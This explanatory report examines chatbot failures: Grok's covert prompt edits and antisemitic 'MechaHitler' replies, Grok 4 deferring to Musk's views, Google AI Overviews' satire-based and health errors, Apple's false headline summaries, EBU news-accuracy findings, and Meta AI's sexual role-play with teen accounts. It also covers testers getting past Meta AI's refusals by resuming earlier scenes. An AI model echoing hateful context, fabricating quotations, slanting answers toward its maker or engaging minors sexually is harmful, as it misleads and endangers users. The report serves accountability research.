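In February 2025, days after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Some had turned on a setting that displays the model's working notes, which mentioned an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025). A user quoted by Latin Times (2025) said the line was in the part of the prompt that handles search results.

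The instruction told Grok to discard some of the evidence without telling it what to conclude, so a reader who saw only the answer would have had no sign that anything was missing. Grok's assessment had not changed. When Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, put users' questions to Grok, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out. He added that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see its prompts. Outsiders did catch the line within a weekend, but by Babuschkin's account, one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval.

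### May: "white genocide" in unrelated threads

The same weakness did more damage on 14 May, when Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory that white South Africans are being systematically killed, into replies on other subjects. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025) lists affected threads about sports, Pope Leo and Trump's visit to Qatar. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reports that in a thread about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Grok gave a short answer about Kennedy and then wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real".

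Reporters confirmed the fault by reproducing it. Gizmodo searched X for the word "puppy", picked a harmless post by a comedy writer, and got the same kind of reply. CNBC got similar answers from several accounts. The Daily Beast reported that NBC News had counted more than 20 off-topic posts. The spread across unrelated threads on one day pointed to a change in the system.

Grok gave several conflicting explanations of its behavior. It told some users that xAI had instructed it to raise the topic, and told Mediaite that an update to its training had given the topic too much weight. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that Grok had also shown the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci the supposed text of the new instruction, but warned that a chatbot can invent such text.

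xAI's statement supported the first explanation. Someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The person had bypassed the company's code review, in which a colleague checks each change. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* notes that xAI disclosed neither the person's name nor exactly what had changed. Platformer pointed out that Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares claims about violence against white people there. That made many people suspect him, but it is not evidence that he ordered the edit.

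When asked how many Jews were murdered in the Holocaust, Grok also expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million, saying that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change, which is possible, but a line about South Africa is not an obvious cause. A more likely cause is an instruction in the prompt that xAI published after the incident. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the prompt told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority. A model that follows this literally may doubt well-documented death tolls as well as rumors.

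xAI promised three changes: stricter checks on prompt edits, constant monitoring of Grok's replies, and publication of the prompts on GitHub. It said that the public would be able to review and comment on every change, IT-Online reported.

### July: sixteen hours

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". PolitiFact reported that xAI changed the published prompt over that holiday weekend. According to Fortune (2025), xAI added instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Users soon noticed a shift to the right in Grok's answers. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

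Much worse replies followed on 8 July. When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, it named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." "Every damn time" is a stock antisemitic phrase. When users asked about it, Grok said that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". Another user asked which historical figure would best deal with "anti-white hate". Grok chose Hitler and described camps approvingly. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a version of Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Maginative (2025) reproduces several of these exchanges.

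xAI deleted some of the posts and switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, California time. Late on the Friday it published an apology for Grok's "horrific behavior" and a technical account on Grok's own X account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to this account, an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had changed the code that prepares Grok's input before the model receives it. The update brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired, and added them to the prompt. They stayed in force for 16 hours.

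Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's insulting remarks about Polish politicians. After Grok insulted President Erdoğan, a Turkish court ordered a block, and the authorities cut off access to some of Grok's content.

### How three lines and a hostile thread combine

xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing one part of a system at a time and checking whether the fault disappears. It identified three lines among the old instructions. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The last told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information already in the post.

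Each instruction sounds harmless in ordinary use. But if several people in a thread are sneering at an activist because of her surname and someone asks Grok who she is, the instruction on tone directs it to match the sneering. The instruction on engagement discourages a plain summary, since the thread already contains the facts, and favors a new remark in the same spirit. The instruction on offending people removes a reason to hold back. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, making the context for the next request even more hostile. xAI described the same effect, saying the instructions made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech, instead of refusing.

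Testers could miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the odds of a hateful reply are normally 1 to 9,999, and a hostile thread and the three lines of new instructions each multiply those odds by 50. Either change alone gives about one hateful reply in 200, but both together give odds of 2,500 to 9,999, or about one reply in five. A tester who tried the new instructions only on polite posts, or hostile posts only under the previous instructions, would see a small problem and might not guess how large it becomes when the two are combined.

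xAI said that it normally tests Grok's specialized prompt against the range of people who use X before releasing a change. The July fault came from code outside the model that altered the prompt, and those tests evidently did not catch it. OpenAI's simulated conversations, described earlier, missed faults for a similar reason when the test software differed from the live product.

### The language model's share

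xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The timing supports this. Versions of Grok had answered on X for months without praising Hitler, the replies came during the 16 hours when the old lines were active, and xAI reported no trouble in other services that used its models. A later test by the New York Times, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarizes, found that a version sold to businesses without X's instructions gave fairly neutral answers to political questions. But those were survey questions, and nobody had placed them in a thread full of slurs.

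About a day after the apology appeared, Musk disagreed with his company's account. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes, that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large language model before the operator adds instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point to NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet, and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce the toxic part.

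The content of the replies supports Musk and Hall here. None of the three lines mentions Jews, surnames or Hitler, so Grok must have drawn the association between a Jewish surname and left-wing activism from its training data, the thread, or posts it had fetched. xAI could have narrowed this down by publishing the full context of a few of the worst replies, but its account includes none. Without that context, outsiders could not run the same threads and instructions on another company's model to see how much of the fault was specific to Grok.

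Musk had earlier blamed users, writing on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That explanation fits Grok's answer to the question about "anti-white hate", which invited an extremist response, although the user did not ask for Hitler by name. It doesn't account for the Steinberg reply, because the user had asked only who was in a picture. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

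Grok tended to match the posts around it even before the July update. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. The researchers read all 366 and found that most followed one of two patterns. In some cases, users had asked Grok to play a character. One, for example, wanted a statement about floods in Nepal translated in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. In others, a user swore and Grok swore back. One flagged reply, from 17 March, begins by calling the user a "dipshit" and then gives an ordinary factual answer about a government web page.

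The detector flagged no threats and no attacks on any group's identity, although the period included 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because X had removed some posts before they collected their data. Bobek and colleagues also had to leave out any exchange whose request or reply they could no longer retrieve. Because of these omissions, neither sample is a good guide to Grok's worst days, though both represent its ordinary days well.

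xAI is probably right that the update set off the episode. The model's tendency to copy the tone around it, and what it had learned about Jews from the internet, then shaped the replies. This matters for the repair, because deleting three lines ends one outbreak but leaves a model that some other sentence, or some other thread, could push the same way.

### Grok 4 looks itself up

xAI released Grok 4 that same week. When users asked "What is your surname?", the model had none, so it searched the web, found jokes about the previous days' scandal, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had deleted the instructions that led to the name, but the name now appeared in search results. In 2023, Bing Chat had similarly turned hostile toward a student after finding his post about its rules.

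Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions. When asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance "could provide context", and answered "Israel". *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reported that the programmer Simon Willison and two others saw such searches. Another user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

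This time xAI did not report any instruction to consult Musk. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and tried to align itself with the company by searching for what xAI or Musk had said. A model that has information about its maker, has a search tool and must give an opinion can do this without anyone planning it. The case shows that an operator can influence a chatbot's answers without giving it instructions about them.

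xAI answered with more instructions. It told Grok that its responses must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs "of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". For questions about Grok's own identity or preferences, it told the model that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching. It later added "even when asked", presumably because users could still get around the rule by requesting a search. The rule has a cost, since it also steers Grok away from accurate reporting about itself. The Decoder (2025) found a comment in the updated prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI itself saw the new lines as temporary.

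In November 2025, Grok praised Musk extravagantly, at one point rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk again blamed users, this time for "adversarial prompting". That month Grok also repeated, in a reply in French, the Holocaust deniers' claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. It was Grok's second lapse on the Holocaust in six months, and the unauthorized edit that xAI had blamed for the first, in May, was unlikely to explain it.

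### What published prompts let outsiders check

*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies to have published their chatbots' instructions. The benefit of publication is clearest from earlier research done without it. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues put scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories to several chatbots, including Grok, for *Just Asking Questions* (2025). They describe their method as spot-checks because they could not see any chatbot's code, training data or instructions. Such checks can show that a chatbot handles one theory badly but not which part of the system is responsible.

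Published prompts allow a better experiment. The New York Times tested Grok through its programming interface with the prompts that xAI had used on different dates, asking the same 41 political questions each time. Since the reporters changed only the prompt, they could attribute differences in the answers to it. They found that the edits up to 11 July had moved more than half of the answers to the right. But the experiment couldn't recreate the threads that Grok reads on X, which also contributed to the July problem.

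The method also depends on the published text being complete, and in July it was not. On 8 July a user named Aaron Reichlin-Melnick noticed that xAI had just deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from GitHub, and he suggested that the line had caused the Nazi posts. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* reported his theory, which was reasonable on the public evidence. But four days later xAI blamed different lines. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the one about offending people and found that it had never appeared in the published history. Outsiders therefore had to rely on xAI to learn that the deleted line was not the cause, or at least not the main one.

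Willison noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand and recommended a system that would publish each new version automatically. Such a system would have exposed the February line and the May edit almost at once, provided that the employees had changed the published file. It might not have exposed the July lines, because separate code added them to the prompt, so Grok could have received instructions that were not in the file.

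Outsiders cannot reliably learn a chatbot's instructions by asking it. Users of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, reported that it refused to show its prompt and said it had been ordered to refuse. Willison first took this as a retreat from openness, then added that a display fault might explain it, and later that the model might have been searching the web for the ordinary Grok 4's prompt. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell which explanation was right. To check a single bad reply, an outsider would need to know the model version and have a record of everything the model received before writing the reply, including the final prompt, the thread and the fetched posts. xAI could publish such a record for Grok more easily than most operators could for their chatbots, since the thread and the reply are already public.

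## False answers and headlines drawn from other people's text

Grok's worst posts in July 2025 took their tone partly from the threads around them. Search summaries and news alerts take their facts from other people's text. The software can repeat a bad page accurately, as Google's did when it recommended eating rocks, or garble a good source, as Apple's did when it turned BBC headlines into a false report about a murder suspect. Choosing pages more carefully would have prevented the advice about rocks but not Apple's error, because Apple's software already had accurate headlines to work from.

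Developers use retrieval partly to keep models from making things up, as Galactica did with nonexistent papers, but a retrieved page helps only if it is accurate and the model represents it correctly.

### How a joke became Google's answer

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. An Overview is a short answer that a language model writes and Google displays above the ordinary links. Within days people were sharing screenshots of an Overview that recommended eating at least one small rock a day and another that suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

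An Overview starts with a search. When someone typed "How many rocks should I eat?", Google's software ranked the pages in its index by how well they seemed to match. A ranking always has a top page, even if every page is a poor match. Suppose the best page for "how long to boil an egg" scores 0.9 out of 1 and the best page about eating rocks scores 0.2. Software that takes the top results whatever their scores will treat the two queries alike.

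The system then chooses which pages to use. Liz Reid, the head of search at Google, wrote that practically nobody had asked the rocks question before the screenshots spread and that little serious content addressed it, a gap known as a data void. One of the few pages that did address it was a satirical article from The Onion, which a company that makes geological software had republished on its own site. That site's subject matched the question, and a reader there would have had less reason to expect a joke than on The Onion's site.

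The model then summarized the page accurately, but a summary of satire tends to keep the claim and lose the deadpan tone and absurd detail that mark it as a joke. Finally, Google displayed the result at the top of the search results in its own plain style. Readers had to click through to find out that the advice came from The Onion, whose headline they might have recognized as a joke in a list of ten links.

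The software took the glue answer from a joke in a Reddit thread that was about eleven years old. There was no data void in this case, because the web has plenty of serious advice about keeping cheese on pizza. Reid pointed out that forums are often a good source of first-hand experience, and excluding them would remove useful cooking tips along with the joke.

### Google's explanation and repairs

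In an explanation published at the end of May 2024, Reid wrote that Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other chatbots might, because Google built them to show only information that top web results back up. She said errors usually came from misreading queries or nuances of language on a page, or from a lack of good pages. She also said Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that copy an answer from a single page, but she gave no figure for either.

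Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries*, a post on a technology blog, called her reasoning almost circular. Google had advertised Overviews with an unusual request, a week of microwave meals for a student in a dorm, and was now blaming the rocks failure on an unusual request. The objection is only partly fair. Few people ask for that exact meal plan, but the web has many serious pages about microwave cooking for the model to combine, and almost none about eating rocks. The objection is stronger for the glue answer, which Google could not blame on a shortage of pages. The post also quotes Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who argued that the design wrongly assumes Google's ranking favors accurate pages over pages whose owners have gamed it.

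Rich Sanger, a search specialist quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, questioned whether the answers came from the pages. He read a Google patent as describing a model that sometimes writes from its training data and then looks for sources. A patent doesn't establish how a product works, but a later test of health answers gave his suspicion some support.

Reid also said that many of the screenshots were fake. She said Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression never appeared, and encouraged people to check suspicious screenshots by running the search themselves. If the answer appears, the screenshot is probably real. If it doesn't, the screenshot isn't necessarily fake, because Google was removing some answers that week and may have removed that one.

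Google said in the post that it had found a content policy violation on less than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. It defined a violation as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so an Overview that gives the wrong year for a battle doesn't count. If 9% of answers were wrong, 7 million answers would include 630,000 errors, and the violation rate could still be below one in 7 million. Because the figure is based on unique queries, each query counts once, however many people typed it. Google did not say how it looked for violations, or whether the rocks and glue answers were among them.

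Google reported more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, so that they would not produce an Overview, and limited the use of satire and humor. It restricted user-generated content in answers that could mislead, and stopped showing Overviews for kinds of query where they had not been helpful. It added further restrictions on Overviews for health queries, and already aimed to show none for hard news. In the boiled egg example, several of these changes amount to setting a minimum score below which Google shows only links. This helps with data voids, but a popular page that is wrong can still score above the minimum.

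### How accurate Overviews were in 2025 and 2026

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) partly tested Reid's comparison with featured snippets by running 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Overviews appeared for 84% of them and snippets for 33%. Where both appeared on the same page, human annotators found them inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. These conflicts don't show which feature was wrong, and two equally accurate features can contradict each other if they fail on different questions. Only 11% of Overviews and 7% of snippets included medical safeguards. The study did not find that Overviews took on the positive or negative slant of the question, a bias that other studies had reported in AI search engines.

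Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to a newer version of Gemini. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%.

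Google said the study had "serious holes". Some estimates based on it are overstated. Search Engine Land combined the error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But the calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions, when many people search only to find a particular website.

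Health answers have had the most demanding test. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, between 16 and 18 September 2026. For each question, physicians had listed points that a good answer should make and claims it should avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, so the 2024 health restrictions evidently did not exclude questions like these.

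The researchers first checked whether the cited pages supported the statements in the Overviews. They used HallOumi, a claim-checking model that Oumi makes and had also used in its own test. It found support for 47.1% of the statements that it could check against a cited page. When the researchers checked 100 statements by hand, they disagreed with HallOumi on 19, and in 16 of those they found support that it had missed. After correcting for this, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. Oumi's figure for unverifiable answers may be too high for the same reason. In one clear failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

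Agnoli and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4.1, to grade the Overviews against the physicians' lists. Overviews passed a general check for factual errors 93.4% of the time. But for 2,065 questions the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. Those included 28% of the Overviews that had passed the general check. Most of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for omissions. On the 413 questions that called for emergency care, 94.9% of Overviews sent the person to get it with the right urgency, and about 21 did not.

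The test probably makes Overviews look somewhat worse than they are for a typical search. HealthBench's questions are longer than most searches, and its physicians were thinking of chatbot replies, which are longer than Overviews. When the researchers repeated the analysis on short, single questions, their main conclusions held.

An Overview's score had almost no relation to how well the cited pages supported it. The 320 Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Sanger suggested that the model writes largely from what it learned in training and the links come afterwards. That could explain the result, but Agnoli and colleagues could not distinguish it from other explanations, such as out-of-date pages. If Sanger is right, Reid's account describes the rocks answer well but not most health answers, and better pages would improve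 the links more than the answers.

### How a short summary changes the news

A summary can also be false when every source is correct, and summaries of news alerts are especially prone to this because they are so short. Suppose a phone's software must fit three ten-word alerts into one line of twelve words, leaving about four words for each story. "Court issues warrant for the arrest of the former minister" could become "Minister wanted by court", which is accurate, or "Former minister arrested today", which is false. A model trained to produce likely text may produce the second, because news stories about ministers and arrests more often report an arrest than a warrant. The software can also attach one story's verb to another story's subject.

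Apple's notification summaries, part of Apple Intelligence, made errors of this kind in late 2024. In November, a summary of New York Times alerts stated that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In December, days after the feature reached Britain, a summary of BBC alerts included the line "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of an American health insurance executive. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The summary appeared with the BBC's logo, so readers had reason to blame the BBC, which complained to Apple. Nobody outside Apple knows how its model produced the line.

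Apple first promised to make clearer which alerts its software had summarized. In January 2025, after more false summaries, it paused the feature for news and entertainment apps. The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologises For Racial N-Word News Alert In BAFTA Controversy Coverage* (2026) describes Apple as having scrapped its AI alerts after the Mangione error, but the pause was temporary. News summaries returned later in 2025 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning. The warning is accurate, but users who follow it must check the original, which the summary was meant to save them from reading.

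In October 2023, Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian article about a young woman found dead at a school in Sydney. Beside it, Microsoft's software placed a poll asking readers to guess whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. The poll did not misquote anything, so checking its facts against the article would not have caught the problem, which was adding a poll to a story about a death. Some readers blamed the Guardian and its reporter. The Guardian's publisher complained, and Microsoft switched off its automatic polls on news articles.

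In August of that year, a Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa had listed the city's food bank, a charity for people who can't afford food, among the attractions and advised visitors to go on an empty stomach. Microsoft said that no large language model had written the guide, though many accounts treat it as an AI failure. The company said the text was produced by a combination of algorithmic techniques and human review, and it attributed the mistake to human error.

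### Whether AI wrote Google's BAFTA alert

In February 2026, Google apologized for sending phones a news alert that spelled out a racial slur. John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette's syndrome, had involuntarily shouted the slur at the BAFTA film awards in London while two Black actors, Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, were on stage. The alert linked to The Hollywood Reporter's article about the episode and invited readers to "See more on" the slur. Google removed the alert. Nobody outside the company knows how many people received it.

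Google said AI was not involved in a news alert it sent containing a racial slur, according to TheWrap's *Google Apologizes for 'Sinners' News Alert That Included Spelled-Out Racial Slur* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Google Apologizes After News Alert Spells Out N-Word* reports Google's explanation that its system recognized a euphemism for the slur and put the slur itself in the alert, and that the safety filters did not trigger. Engadget's *Google sent an AI-generated push alert that included a racial slur* had repeated an early report by the trade publication Deadline that AI generated the alert. The Daily Beast notes that Deadline later added a clarification.

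The OECD incident monitor's entry *Google AI Push Notification Includes Racial Slur, Prompts Apology* still describes the alert as AI-generated. The entry's text is itself labeled "AI generated", and a notice on the page says the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The monitor's software writes entries from news articles, so this one probably repeats an error from early coverage like Engadget's.

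Probably no language model wrote the slur, although the only evidence for this is Google's own statement. Software that matches euphemisms to the terms they replace may count as AI under a broad definition, and Google did not describe how its software works. Either way, the case resembles Apple's more than the rocks answer, because The Hollywood Reporter's article was sound and Google's software added the slur.

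### The BBC and EBU studies

Individual cases can't show how often assistants distort the news. In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, a search assistant that answers with links. BBC journalists found significant problems in more than half of the answers. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, according to DW.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then organized a much larger study with the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without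 knowing which assistant had written which. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, and the separation of fact from opinion. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or seriously weakened the answer.

Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The table gives the rates for each assistant. The rates for factual errors and missing context are the EBU's published counts divided by the number of answers, and the rates for altered quotations cover only answers that quoted someone.

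| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual errors | Altered or invented quotations | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini looks far worse than the other assistants because of its sourcing, although journalists flagged significant factual errors in fewer of its answers than in any other assistant's. It gave no direct link to a source in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made wrong or uncheckable claims about sources, such as "according to CBC News" followed by links to other outlets. The test may have encouraged false attributions, because every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to use that material without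 doing so. People who ask the same questions without that request might see fewer of them.

Some of the answers accurately repeated satirical or outdated sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a comic radio segment and presented its jokes as fact. Google had announced limits on satire in Overviews a year earlier, but these evidently did not protect users of its Gemini chatbot. Perplexity used a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 that had been correct when it appeared.

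Other answers misrepresented reliable sources. Gemini wrote that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered goods including "fentanyl-related items", when the White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham and altered a third. It also told Georgia's public broadcaster that, according to the broadcaster itself, Musk had not made a Nazi salute. It based this on finding nothing about a salute on the broadcaster's site. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April.

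The study has two main weaknesses. The public broadcasters that ran it have an interest in the result, because they compete with assistants for an audience and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They tried to limit the effect of this by hiding the assistants' names and checking every significant issue a second time. The study also left out AI Overviews, Google's most widely seen summaries, which often did not appear for its news questions. That is consistent with Reid's statement that Google tries not to show them for hard news.

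Assistants improved between the two rounds. In the BBC's set of answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, but the first round used paid versions of some assistants while the second used free ones, and the second had fewer fast-moving stories. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. EBU (2025) announced that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis.

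Assistants also became less likely to decline a question, refusing 3% in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the EBU study. The EBU cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the web. Google fixed the rocks question by showing no Overview for it. An assistant that answers nearly everything loses that protection against false answers. One of the questions the assistants handled worst was "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and in the first days the right answer would often have been that nobody knew yet.

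## Chatbot personas and content rules inside social apps

Apple's software garbled the BBC's headlines unintentionally, but some of the worst output from chatbots in social apps came from models that followed their operator's rules or whose operator had set none. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had written rules that allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Placement also mattered, because these chatbots appeared in the same message lists as a user's friends.

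### Meta's characters

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in February 2023 that a new product group would work on "A.I. personas" (Fortune, 2023). That autumn the company introduced 28 of them, many linked to athletes, rappers and influencers, according to *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). One, Billie, had the face of the model Kendall Jenner and offered advice as an older sister. Meta deleted the characters within a year. It had also given users a template for building their own characters, which came to make up most of those on its apps.

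Meta's chatbots were cautious at first. In a 2023 contest at the hacker conference Defcon, Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke into misbehaving than its rivals. It was also duller, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). People who worked on the product told the newspaper that Mark Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious, and that Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give minors access to bots that would act out sexual fantasies. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

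Some characters had full social media profiles and posted AI-generated pictures. Few people noticed them until the last days of 2024, when a Meta vice president told the Financial Times about the company's plans for AI characters with bios and profile pictures. Users then found Liv, whose profile described a Black queer mother of two. When Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah questioned the chatbot, it told her that no Black people had worked on it. Like Grok's accounts of its own instructions, this is weak evidence. But the profile showed that Meta had given a chatbot the identity of a Black mother and pictures of a family that did not exist.

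Users also found that they couldn't block these accounts. Meta removed them in January 2025. A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2025) called them part of "an early experiment" and said the company was deleting them to fix the blocking bug. Her explanation did not address the main complaint, which was about the characters themselves.

### Sexual role-play with teenage accounts

The Journal's reporters began testing Meta's chatbots in January 2025 and held hundreds of conversations over several months. Meta AI, the company's main assistant, took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It also did so in the voices of celebrities, including the wrestler and actor John Cena. Meta had paid the performers for their voices and promised not to use them in sexually explicit conversations. Disney objected because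 bots had used its characters.

Meta AI often refused or tried to change the subject, once to building a snowman. Testers could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. That scene was still in the context, so the model could resume the character it had been playing.

Meta called the tests manipulative and said such use was so manufactured that it was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection is fair about frequency, because reporters who are looking for bad replies can't show how many teenagers received them. But a Meta employee had written in an internal note that the assistant would break its rules within a few prompts, even for a user who claimed to be 13. Meta also had the age on each account, so it didn't need to infer a child's age from the conversation.

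Meta had already approved a plan to bar registered teenagers from user-made characters. After the Journal shared its findings, the company created a version of Meta AI for teenage accounts that refused to go beyond kissing, and it restricted explicit talk in the celebrity voices.

### The content standards

In August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", the internal rules for Meta AI and the characters, in a report by Jeff Horwitz, who had also written the Journal article. According to the document, which ran to more than 200 pages, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

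These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The examples of acceptable replies included bedroom role-play with a minor and flattering remarks about a young child's body. The standards prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

Horwitz reports that other passages, unrelated to children, allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech. It could also write a false article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the claim was untrue. And it could tell someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because Meta had no rule requiring accurate information.

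Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, pointed out that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from the platform producing it. Meta had spent years deciding which user posts to leave up, which involves deciding how bad a post can be before it is removed. That habit may have shaped the chatbot rules, although nobody at Meta has said so.

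Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Approvers may have missed the examples in a 200-page document, but Meta didn't explain who wrote them or why nobody objected. The passages remained in the document for about four months after Meta restricted its assistant for teenagers in April. Meta declined to share the revised version.

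### From a written rule to a reply

Staff and contractors use a document like this to grade chatbot replies. It lists requests, possible replies, and which replies are acceptable. Under a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, Meta's guide showed the forbidden image next to a permitted substitute in which she holds an enormous fish. Fox News later described another leaked Meta guide, which contractors use to train the chatbot to handle requests about child sexual exploitation.

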